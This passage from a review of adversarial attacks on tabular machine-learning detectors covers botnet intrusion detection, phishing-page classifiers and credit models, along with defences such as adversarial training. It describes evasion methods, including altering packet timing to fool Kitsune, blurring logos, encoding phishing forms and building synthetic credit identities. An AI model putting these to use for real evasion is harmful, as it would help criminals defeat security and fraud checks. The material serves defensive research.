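In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered recorded traffic instead of rows of extracted features. Their attacker never sees the detector's verdicts or scores but can collect some benign traffic to learn from.

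The attack has two stages. First, a pair of neural networks learns to turn each malicious row into a nearby row that resembles benign traffic. This target row doesn't have to correspond to any real traffic. The second stage searches for real packets that come close to it:

minimise the distance between E(t′) and f\* over t′ in M(t),

where t is the original traffic, M(t) the set of changes that keep it working, E(t′) the row that the altered traffic produces, and f\* the target row. The search uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates moves partly towards the best solution each has found and partly towards the best that any has found.

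The attacker keeps every original packet in order but can change the gaps between packets. In the main tests, the attacker could add one packet for every two original ones and make the traffic last up to five times as long.

The botnet traffic came from Mirai, a program that infects cameras and other household devices. Kitsune stopped flagging 99.4% of the Mirai packets it had originally flagged, or 83.5% when the attacker didn't know which features it used. Knowing the features mattered more for some other attacks. The evasion rate for port scans, which look for open services on a machine, fell from 97.7% to 35.6% without that knowledge.

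Kitsune had flagged about 7,400 of the roughly 8,100 Mirai packets, so at an evasion rate of 99.4% it would still flag about 43. However, its precision of 98% implies about 150 false alarms on the benign packets in the same test, and an analyst might well miss the 43 real alarms among them.

#### Other detectors

Han and colleagues also trained six models on each of two feature sets, one from Kitsune and one summarising flows. The figures are the share of previously flagged Mirai traffic that evaded detection.

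| Model | Kitsune's features | Flow features |
|---|---|---|
| KitNET, the model in Kitsune | 99.4% | 38.9% |
| Logistic regression | 54.7% | 40.7% |
| Decision tree | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| Support vector machine | 40.3% | 84.6% |
| Neural network | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| Isolation forest | 33.6% | 37.3% |

Han and colleagues conclude that flow features are slightly more robust than Kitsune's. That holds for four of the six models, but the support vector machine did far worse with flow features. Han and colleagues also conclude from the Mirai results that traditional models resist the attack better than deep networks. That conclusion depends mostly on KitNET's results, since the ordinary neural network did better than logistic regression on both sets of features, and better than the decision tree on Kitsune's.

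An earlier white-box attack that makes similar changes to packets did worse than the new attack against every model, even though it assumes full knowledge of the detector. Against the isolation forest with Kitsune's features, it evaded detection 0.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the new attack. Knowing more about a detector can't make an attacker less capable, so the older attack's low score reflected a weak search. A defender who had tested only against that attack would have thought the isolation forest could detect almost every evasion attempt.

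#### Did the altered traffic still work?

Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in a test network of virtual machines. The original and altered Mirai scans each found eight open devices. But attacks that flood a target with traffic became weaker because the longer gaps reduced their bandwidth.

This is better evidence than checking rows against a list of rules. But the attack ran offline on a complete recording, whereas a live bot would have to choose its changes before it knew how the other machines would respond. The Mirai test also covers only scanning for new victims, so it provides little evidence on whether a bot could hide its contact with the control server.

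### More search on CTU-13

In the 2024 CTU-13 tests described earlier, only the genetic search, MOEVA, evaded any of the networks. Its standard run lasted 100 generations, and Simonetto and colleagues then varied that number. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

| Network | Before attack | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
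| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RLN shows most clearly the risk of stopping the search too early. Increasing the search from 50 to 100 generations lowered its robust accuracy by less than two points, which could easily have passed for a plateau. Doubling it again to 200 generations lowered robust accuracy by another 70 points. Someone who had stopped at 100 generations would have reported RLN as one of the most robust networks in the study.

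The structure of the data makes this kind of search slow. Adding one connection changes several columns for a port together, so a random change to only one of them often breaks a rule. In the longest run, MOEVA scores about 100,000 candidate rows for each record.

FENCE avoids much of this work because it changes the columns for a port together. Its success on one-minute Neris rows shows that gradients can be useful on CTU-13, so the other gradient attacks probably failed because of how they handled the constraints. But Chernikova and Oprea attacked a plain neural network and used a different distance scale, so their result doesn't show that FENCE would defeat TabTransformer or STG within a budget of 0.5.

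#### The two networks that held out

TabTransformer and STG withstood ten times the standard search, which is much better evidence of robustness than a single short run, but not proof. With a distance budget of 5 instead of 0.5, TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell to 86.5% in only 100 generations. Valid evasions therefore exist for some of its rows, though they may be far from the originals.

STG stayed at 95.3% even with the larger budget. It learns to ignore some columns and may rely mainly on ones the attacker can't change, in which case its robustness would be real, at least under this study's assumptions about which columns those are. Alternatively, its score may barely change when a column changes slightly, which would give the search no information about which changes help.

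Anyone with the trained STG model could begin to distinguish these explanations by listing the columns it uses. If all of them were fixed, no permitted change could alter the classification. Running FENCE on both networks would be a useful second test, because it makes the coordinated changes that MOEVA has to find by chance.

### An intrusion detector with four features

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, used their tool, AURORA, to test a CatBoost boosted-tree model trained on GeNIS, a newer dataset for detecting network intrusions in general, not only botnets. The model used four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between sent packets, the protocol and the connection state. AURORA runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust.

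The attacks targeted 1,000 rows, 737 of them intrusions. The constrained attacks had to use whole numbers for bytes and choose exactly one protocol and one state. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, always follows such rules.

| Attack | All predictions changed | Intrusions relabelled as benign, in a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 81.8% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 48.3% |
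| Boundary Attack, unconstrained | 68.8% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 84.5% |

The unconstrained results do not measure real risk. HopSkipJump, for example, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. A2PM's result matters more because the attack obeyed the constraints and still changed more predictions than either unconstrained attack. It also processed all the rows in less than a fifth of a second, compared with about three minutes for HopSkipJump.

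The model's worst-case AURORA score was 13 with the constrained attacks and 73 with the unconstrained ones. Most of this gap arises because only the constrained set included A2PM, a stronger attack. Without A2PM, the constrained score would be about 56 by the paper's formula. AURORA also heavily discounts impossible rows, which raises the unconstrained score.

AURORA's test of realism is also lenient. It applies no penalty as long as a row's distance from the original stays below a threshold. Switching a category counts as a distance of 2, and the threshold here is just over 4, so an attack can replace both the protocol and the connection state without penalty. A real attacker often can't do that, because an attack that relies on TCP may not work over UDP, and the connection state depends partly on the other machine. Silva and colleagues suggest that future work add rules about links between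 features.

A2PM's rows had a typical distance of about 2.05, consistent with one switched category and a small numerical change. The 84.5% success rate may therefore depend heavily on whether an intruder could switch that category in practice.

### Old and artificial traffic

Sebastian Garcia and colleagues published CTU-13 in 2014, so its traffic is at least 12 years old. Encrypted web pages normally travelled over TCP then, but many sites now use HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. A detector that counts the two protocols separately on each port would therefore record a different pattern on an uninfected network today. FENCE takes its limits for bytes and durations from the training data, so those limits would need updating too.

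The CTU-13 dataset covers a narrow range of botnets. According to *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), it has 13 captures from six botnet families, on a network with hundreds of hosts. The researchers who made the dataset infected machines on purpose, so the labels for botnet traffic are reliable. The benign labels are less certain because the 2019 paper counts "background" flows as benign along with the flows labelled normal. If a computer on the campus already had an undetected infection, its traffic would train the model to treat a botnet as harmless.

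Simonetto and colleagues used an even narrower version. Their accuracy figures are consistent with the same 407 Neris rows that Chernikova and Oprea tested (388 of 407 is 95.3%). All the results in the table of search lengths therefore appear to come from one capture of one botnet. Rows from the same infected machine also tend to resemble each other, so 407 of them are weaker evidence than 407 separate infections would be.

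Simonetto and colleagues report a botnet share of 0.7%, which probably describes only this test portion, since 407 of about 55,000 rows is 0.74%. By Chernikova and Oprea's counts, 3,869 of 198,128 rows, or 2%, are botnet traffic in what seems to be the whole dataset.

Intrusion datasets may also be too easy. *Tracking Temporal Evolution of Network Activity for Botnet Detection* (2019) cites decision trees that often identified more than 99% of both botnet and legitimate traffic in CTU-13. Silva and colleagues' CatBoost model reached 99.7% accuracy on GeNIS with only four features. Such high scores can mean that the classes are easy to separate, but they can also come from quirks of the test network, such as attack programs that always run with the same settings. A model that learns such a quirk may be fragile for a reason that wouldn't apply on other networks. It could also miss a new botnet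 that makes no attempt to hide.

Recent research sometimes uses old traffic. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of data from a 1999 competition. GeNIS is more recent, but the AURORA test covers one model and 1,000 rows.

Drift in ordinary traffic can help either the attacker or the defender. As a network changes, an old model produces more false alarms, and a security team that raises the threshold in response makes evasion easier. But drift also makes the attacker's information outdated. Han and colleagues' attack learns its targets from benign traffic that the attacker has collected, and those targets may stop looking normal once the network changes or the defender retrains the detector.

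## Do real attackers do this?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, with access to the model or a good substitute and plenty of time to search. Many people who run real detectors doubt that criminals do anything similar. The best-known case for this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a research seminar in July 2022 where attendees from industry kept telling the academics that "real attackers guess".

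The objection mixes three claims: that attackers adapt to detectors of any kind, including blocklists and human reviewers; that they target the learned model in particular; and that they use an optimisation program to find a change that works. A phisher who registers a new domain every hour is adapting to blocklists and may never have thought about a classifier.

### Phishing pages that got past a deployed model

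Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This is weak evidence, because an attack appears in the database only if someone notices it, works out the cause and reports it.

They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages got scores close to the decision boundary, and analysts had to check them by hand. The vast majority didn't resemble anything in the model's training data. A phisher can produce such a page by accident, for example by imitating a brand that the training data didn't cover.

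The researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which copies a record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists what they found:

| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name written in another style | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Logo cropped | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
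| Logo replaced with another | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login disguised | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about one and a half tricks per page. The first seven concern the logo or the company name and account for 120. The model compared a page's appearance with stored images of known brands, so these changes affected the evidence it relied on most. They also take little effort, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that phishers have used such techniques for decades.

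It is harder to tell whether the phishers meant to fool the model. A logo may be blurry because someone enlarged a small image, and a company name may be missing because of carelessness. A screenshot also doesn't show whether a person or a program made the change.

The way the company collected these pages is a more serious problem for the argument. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same detector. It scores its confidence that a page imitates a particular brand, labels high-scoring pages phishing and low-scoring pages benign, and sends the rest to a queue for analysts. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.3, and an ordinary phishing page scores 0.9. A phisher who blurs the logo might lower the score to 0.6, which puts the page in the queue. A phisher who runs a good optimisation program might lower it to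 0.2, and the page passes as benign. Only the first page could appear in the case study. The sample therefore consists of pages that only partly evaded the detector, and the most successful evasions would be missing whatever method produced them.

Getting past this model was also not enough to get past the company's whole system. According to PromptRiskDB, other components identified the phishing sites. Draganovic and colleagues call the 9,000 pages "evasions", but for many of them that probably means only that one component gave an uncertain result.

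#### Whether the pages still fooled people

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a classifier. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two user studies with 235 participants each. One group judged ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones. The other judged evasive pages, some made in the lab and some drawn from 28 of the 100 real pages. Participants recognised the real evasive pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages, so the tricks that helped those pages evade the classifier probably also meant that fewer people fell for them.

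The laboratory pages did better. Adding images at the bottom, showing the password as the user types it, or changing the background left a page about as convincing as before. Only adding typing errors made people noticeably more suspicious. A phisher optimising against both the model and the victim would have good reason to prefer the first three changes, so the crude pages from July 2022 suggest that the attackers were guessing.

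All the participants in that study knew it was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that their study was about phishing. They found that the best of the real evasive pages deceived most people, including IT experts, though most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made.

### Why guessing can be cheaper than searching

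Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a criminal will choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers measure cost badly. Their example is the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest, in which teams tried to get pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise. A criminal who pays for working hours might well have preferred the third-place team, even though it needed almost twice as many queries.

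Researchers rarely count those hours. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human labour.

Deployed systems can also make it harder for attackers to learn from each attempt. In Facebook's spam detector, another of the paper's case studies, the first layers block high-volume activity, such as repeated queries, and deep learning mostly handles the few events that reach the last layer. The final decision combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer whose message disappears can't easily tell which change caused the block. This hinders query attacks such as HopSkipJump, which need a clear answer to each attempt before they can choose the next one.

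### Surveys of practitioners and incidents

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI systems. Their main results describe what outsiders could do to those systems, not what anyone had done. Only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when outsiders didn't need to see the model, as in a black-box attack.

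The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. Of the participants, 36.5% said none, about 16% said fewer than 100, and about 16% said there was no limit. Only 4.8% gave a figure between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 black-box attacks in an earlier comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers study an uncommon setting. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or no limit, and those made up about 24% of the sample.

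These figures apply only loosely to the classifiers discussed here. About 13 participants worked in finance or insurance and about 37 in cybersecurity. Public access also helps attackers less in lending, where anyone can apply but each applicant gets few tries.

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how detectable attacks would be but couldn't use the answers, which clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale. The survey therefore provides no estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed.

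A companion paper, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), combined earlier reports with new ones to assemble 32 security incidents involving AI. The incidents varied in kind, and many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary security and privacy practices. The count includes only cases the researchers could find, so it can't be turned into a rate. Published reports also tend to omit details of the company and the system, which makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted.

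How common attacks appear to be depends heavily on what counts as one. An earlier questionnaire, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asked whether participants had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Someone could truthfully answer yes after a spammer misspelled a banned word, a customer exploited a software bug or a criminal ran a genetic algorithm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that organisations still lack practical standards for reporting such incidents. Few cases are known partly because so little is recorded.

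### How attackers adapt in each domain

#### Phishing

Abundant evidence shows that phishers adapt to detectors. In 2025, 76% of the initial URLs in phishing messages appeared only once among customers of Cofense, a company that sells phishing defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*. Of those one-off URLs, 94% reused infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. So about 71% of all initial URLs were one-off addresses on familiar infrastructure, and fewer than 5% were one-off addresses on new infrastructure.

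A disposable URL defeats a blocklist that looks for exact matches. It is much less effective against a classifier that measures length and punctuation, because two addresses that differ only in a random code can have the same feature values. A unique code also lets the phisher see which recipient clicked, so some of this variety may have nothing to do with evasion. The figures come from a vendor with an interest in showing that blocklists are inadequate, and they cover only its customers.

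Phishers also hide content. Field reports mostly describe them hiding incriminating material from scanners, whereas the most effective edit in the laboratory added harmless material that visitors couldn't see. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, another vendor's account, describes a kit called NakedPages that encodes the text of its login form and decodes it only in the visitor's browser. The kit also gives the page a new random title each time it loads. Other pages redraw the logo with code or replace it.

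*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) provides more independent evidence. It covers messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every automated security layer. The researchers had to build their own analysis system to get around cloaking. Their sample has the opposite bias to the July 2022 sample, because it contains complete evasions, but only those that a recipient recognised.

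*Inside a Phisher's Mind*, a 2018 study of phishing kits, had already found that phishers were well aware of the systems used against them.

#### Credit

People have long misstated facts on loan applications, whether or not a machine-learning model scores them. In a 2017 study of US mortgages, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared the incomes on applications with tax data for the same zip codes. From 2002 to 2005, incomes on applications outgrew incomes in the tax data most in areas with low credit scores, and those areas later had high default rates. The data don't show who inflated the figures. A broker who earns a commission on each loan may have as much reason to do so as the borrower.

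Mark Garmaise, in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015), found a clearer sign that applicants respond to a decision rule. More mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them, and those just above were much more likely to fall behind on their payments. Borrowers with $95,000 who write $101,000 because they think the lender wants $100,000 would produce this pattern. They can do this without a search program because they need to know or guess only one cut-off.

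Synthetic identities take more planning. A fraudster combines real and invented details, such as one person's Social Security number and a made-up name, and applies for credit. The lender will probably refuse, but the application can lead a credit bureau to open a file on the invented person. The fraudster then builds up a good record, perhaps for years, before borrowing as much as possible and disappearing. The resulting history raises the credit score, including through fields that an ordinary applicant can't type in, but it would work equally well on a loan officer reading a printed credit report.

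#### Botnets

In October 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet known for flooding websites with traffic, had begun renting hundreds of thousands of infected devices to proxy services. Traffic from the services' customers then seems to come from ordinary homes. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that criminals had used a similar network, 911 S5, to get past financial fraud detection systems.

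This disguise protects the customer against a classifier at the bank or website. It does little to hide the infected device from a detector on the device's own network, the kind researchers test on CTU-13. That detector may have more evidence of infection to find because the device now relays strangers' traffic.

Attackers have tools for disguising traffic from infected machines. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation program that criminals also use, can vary the time between a machine's messages to its controller and make the messages resemble ordinary web requests. Analysts know to look for regular timing, and simple rules can detect it, so these settings would be useful to attackers even if nobody used machine learning.

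### Whether attackers aim at the learned model

Few of these examples clearly target a learned model, because cloaking works against any scanner and a new URL works against any blocklist. Cofense's *Phishing Kits Uncovered* describes links that go through legitimate file-sharing sites, redirects and QR codes, which make the final address harder for any software to find. Some attackers leave out the link, so a URL classifier has nothing to examine. According to Help Net Security, 18% of the malicious emails that Cofense identified in 2025 relied on conversation, asking the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task.

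Better evidence would be a change that makes sense only if a model is counting something, such as adding fifty invisible links to a phishing page, since no visitor sees them and no blocklist uses them. The altered logos from July 2022 come closest among the field cases, because the detector in that case compared images. But the phishers may have been trying to avoid simpler image matching or a trademark complaint.

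It is therefore reasonable to think that some phishers deliberately target learned models. The evidence for borrowers and botnet operators is much weaker, because they could be behaving the same way to get past rules or human reviewers. Intent matters less for measuring the damage, since a blurry logo lowers a model's score by the same amount whether or not the phisher meant it to.

### Whether they use optimisation

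No case described here shows a criminal using an optimisation algorithm against one of these classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Some later papers have treated the title as a finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on the absence of known cases, so these citations add no independent evidence. The 2026 paper also argues that an outsider can't see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector or freely query it, and that the features depend on one another, so blind changes such as padding are more practical. This is a good reason to expect few gradient attacks on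 the deployed model itself, but a weaker reason to rule out transfer attacks.

Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, tests them and keeps the best. It treats this as the same attack without the gradient step. MOEVA doesn't use gradients either, and it was far more effective on CTU-13 than gradient attacks.

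Commercial selection can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a phishing service offers ten page templates that get past a filter 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10% of the time. If customers use them equally, 5.5% of pages get through. If customers drop the five that earn least, and those are also the five the filter blocks most often, the rate rises to 8%. If the developer then makes small variations on the remaining templates, the service is running a slow genetic algorithm that selects for income, though the resulting pages would look as if people had made them by guessing.

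#### Evasions that nobody notices

A successful evasion is recorded as benign, so known cases understate the total. The size of the gap depends on what the defender learns later. A lender eventually learns that a borrower has defaulted, but not whether the application was designed to fool the model. A phishing victim may report the theft. A botnet that evades a network's only detector may never be discovered.

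The lack of known cases still loosely limits how many optimised campaigns there could have been. If investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, there would be a 36% chance of recognising none out of 20 and about a 0.004% chance of recognising none out of 200. Having no known cases is therefore compatible with a few dozen campaigns but not with hundreds, unless the chance of recognising each one is much lower than 5%. It may well be, since few organisations look for optimisation when they investigate a missed phishing page.

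The method of attack also affects how likely it is to be discovered. Submitting thousands of nearly identical records to a lender leaves a trail in its logs. In a transfer attack, the attacker does the whole search on a substitute model and submits one finished record, which leaves almost no trail. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that transfer attacks are rare.

### Whether AI tools have made testing cheaper

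Vendors claim that AI has changed the economics of phishing. According to Help Net Security's account of the Cofense research, AI systems support the "generation, testing, and rollout" of campaigns. Josh Bartolomie, Cofense's chief security officer, told the site that attackers use AI to "generate thousands of unique variants of the same attack".

The figures published with these claims measure how varied the attacks are, not whether AI caused the variety. A short script can put a different code in every URL, and the random titles in NakedPages don't require a language model. News reports in 2026 also described EvilTokens and Outsider Enterprise as AI-powered, but a service can use AI to write messages or build pages without using it to test them against a detector.

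Testing a variant involves making it and then finding out whether it passes, and AI mainly reduces the cost of making it. Suppose a person paid $15 an hour takes 20 minutes to redesign a page, and each test uses up a $1 domain. Each tested variant then costs $6. If an AI tool makes the page for 5 cents, the total falls to $1.05. Further improvements in AI can save at most another 5 cents, because the remaining $1 is for the domain.

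Judging by these invented numbers, AI should give the most help to phishers whose target is a filter that runs on the user's own device. They can test pages against a private copy at almost no cost, so cheap variants could turn guessing into a systematic search, and the filter's owner would have no logs of the failed attempts. Loan fraudsters and botnet operators still get little feedback, however cheap the variants are.

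## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training is the most tested defence, and it often helped a great deal in those tests. But some of its best scores come from models that flag a large share of innocent cases. Other defences limit what a model can learn, or add checks outside the model that make evasion slower and more expensive.

### Training on manipulated records

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the smallest average loss on past records. Adversarial training replaces each record with the worst valid version of it:

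minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max of l(h_θ(x′), y) over x′ in V(x) ].

Here V(x) is the set of rows an attacker could make from x without exceeding the budget, breaking any constraint or changing the immutable features. The maximum represents the attacker's best change, and the minimum the defender's best model against it. Kireev and colleagues' version, described earlier, sets each record's budget by what the attacker stands to gain.

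Suppose a network gives a defaulter's application a score of 0.60, and a search finds a valid version with a smaller loan that scores 0.48. The loss on the altered version is 0.73. The training program adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, which might raise the altered version's score to 0.55. The program then has to search again, because a different change may now lower the score most.

Searching with a ten-step gradient attack takes ten extra gradient calculations per row, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. The program usually can't find the true maximum, so it uses the worst row its attack can find. If the attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

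The defence can also harm honest customers. Some people who repay their loans have records much like a defaulter's altered application. If training raises the risk scores of all similar records, it raises theirs too.

### TabularBench and false alarms

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues built more than 200 models from the five networks described earlier, with and without adversarial training and synthetic data, and tested each with the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). The table covers the models trained only on real data. In each cell, the first percentage is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training. The false-alarm columns are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix.

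| Network | Phishing URLs caught under attack | Legitimate URLs flagged | Defaulters caught under attack (LCLD) | Repaying borrowers flagged (LCLD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 38 → 45 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 6 → 9 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 37 → 39 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 36 → 35 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 36 → 6 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 35 → 0 |

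Adversarial training helped TabTransformer and RLN most on loans. If 201 of 1,000 borrowers will default and all 201 use the attack, TabTransformer catches 16 of them after ordinary training and 141 after adversarial training, but it also flags about 50 more of the 799 who would repay. RLN has a better trade-off, going from catching none of the defaulters to catching 127 while flagging only about 15 more of the borrowers who would repay.

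After adversarial training, VIME remained easy to fool on the LCLD loan data, and STG and TabNet became less robust. In Simonetto and colleagues' own table, STG's robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, which contradicts their claim that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases.

The collapse of STG and TabNet after adversarial training was partly due to their classification thresholds. Both models could still rank borrowers moderately well on LCLD, with AUCs of 0.679 and 0.656, down from 0.709 and 0.722. But nearly all their scores had dropped below the threshold, so they flagged almost nobody. On CTU-13, TabNet had an AUC of 0.978 after adversarial training but a recall of 0.2%. A lower threshold would restore much of the lost recall, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the models would then resist an attack.

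The clearest success was defending VIME on botnet traffic, which raised its robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0% without changing its recall or precision when there was no attack. But the test used the standard search of 100 generations, and a longer search had defeated an undefended RLN that looked robust after 100.

#### Why a model that flags everything looks robust

The "accuracy" figures in *TabularBench* are recall on the critical class. After adversarial training, for example, TabNet flags no loans on LCLD. The main table therefore gives its accuracy as 0.0%, even though it classifies 79.9% of all loans correctly, which is the share that borrowers repaid.

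One version of TabNet, which used adversarial training and synthetic loans, has the opposite fault and flags every borrower. Its robust accuracy is 100% because the attacker can't find a row that it accepts.

Simonetto and colleagues leave the most extreme cases out of their main charts, but less extreme models have the same problem. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing URLs is the best in the table above, but a mail filter using it would block more than half of legitimate links.

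The project's leaderboard has the same weakness. A screenshot in the paper ranks STG models for botnet traffic by robust accuracy. The top model reaches 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms are real, and it flags about 57% of benign traffic. The ordinary STG model's robust accuracy is three points lower, but 98.2% of its alarms are real.

This also undermines one of the paper's general findings. On LCLD, the correlation between performance before and under attack rose from 0.15 with ordinary training to 0.76 with adversarial training. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that good models become robust, because both measures are recall. When most attacks fail, a model catches nearly the same cases before and under attack, so the two figures must be close whether the model is accurate or simply flags everyone.

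A fairer test would set each model's threshold so that all the models flag the same share of innocent cases, and then attack the models.

#### Synthetic data

The benchmark also tested six ways of adding artificial rows to the training data. Five use generators that learn to imitate real rows. The sixth, Cutmix, builds each new row by taking half its features from one real row and half from another of the same class. Training used equal numbers of real and artificial rows, and testing used only real ones.

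Synthetic data rescued VIME on loans. With adversarial training alone, its robust accuracy was 10.4%.

| Added data | Robust accuracy | Repaying borrowers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 35% |
| CTGAN | 76.8% | 53% |
| TVAE | 66.1% | 39% |
| Cutmix | 52.9% | 29% |

CTGAN has the highest robust accuracy, but it makes the model flag more than half of the good borrowers. TVAE comes close and flags far fewer of them. Of the three, only Cutmix also reduces false alarms. Such methods can lower robust accuracy in other settings. Adding rows from GOGGLE, another generator, cut RLN's robust accuracy on loans from 63.0% to 32.0%, and Cutmix cut STG's on phishing URLs from 90.0% to 42.7%.

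Simonetto and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single method works best everywhere, but two of their more specific claims are weaker. They report that Cutmix was best in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, but in the appendix it never has the highest robust accuracy on its own. They also report that synthetic data without adversarial training can beat adversarial training alone on phishing URLs. Only two versions of TabNet did so, and they flagged 60% and 77% of legitimate addresses as phishing.

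### Training on impossible records

Finding valid attacks is slow, and training on them can take from three to more than 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the model, data and attack. To save time, a defender might prefer to train on altered rows that ignore the constraints. *On the empirical effectiveness of unrealistic adversarial hardening against realistic adversarial attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Simonetto, 2023) tests whether a model trained this way also resists attacks that could really happen.

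The answer varied by domain:

- **Botnet detection:** training on impossible rows could protect as well as training on realistic ones.
- **Text classification:** it gave only a limited improvement.
- **Malware detection:** it gave little or no protection against attacks that kept the program working.

The botnet result is the most relevant here, and it probably arises because impossible and possible changes to traffic rows push the model's score in similar directions. If a botnet operator can lower the score by adding packets and bytes together, training against a row that raises only the byte count may still make the model less sensitive to bytes. Malware authors have to make quite different changes, because inserting working code alters many features in a coordinated way that small, random-looking edits to the same features may not resemble at all.

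The botnet result may not apply to phishing or credit scoring, which the study didn't cover. A security team could save compute by training on adversarial examples that couldn't occur in real data, but should then test the model against realistic attacks.

### Robust decision trees

Standard adversarial training relies on gradients, so boosted trees and random forests need other defences. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked undefended tree models with CAA, whose genetic search works without gradients. XGBoost's recall fell from 67.9% to 10.3% on loans and from 97.4% to 16.3% on phishing URLs. The random forest's recall fell less, from 64.6% to 27.5% on loans and from 95.9% to 48.3% on phishing URLs.

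In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph (2016) calculate the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble. They represent each yes-or-no test and each leaf with a variable that is either 0 or 1, add equations that keep the variables consistent, and use a solver to find the nearest row whose total score crosses the threshold. If the solver finishes, no closer evasion exists.

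An exact solver could show whether the random forest that largely withstood MOEVA on botnet traffic was robust or whether MOEVA failed to find evasions that exist. It can also include linear constraints, such as most of the botnet relations. The loan instalment formula isn't linear in general, but it becomes linear once the rate and term are fixed. The main drawback is that solving time can grow very quickly with the size of the ensemble.

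Kantchelian and colleagues also used a faster, approximate attack to harden a boosted model. Before adding each new tree, the training program finds rows that evade the existing trees and adds them to the data with their true labels. On images of handwritten digits, this made the model harder to evade without reducing its accuracy.

#### Choosing splits that are expensive to cross

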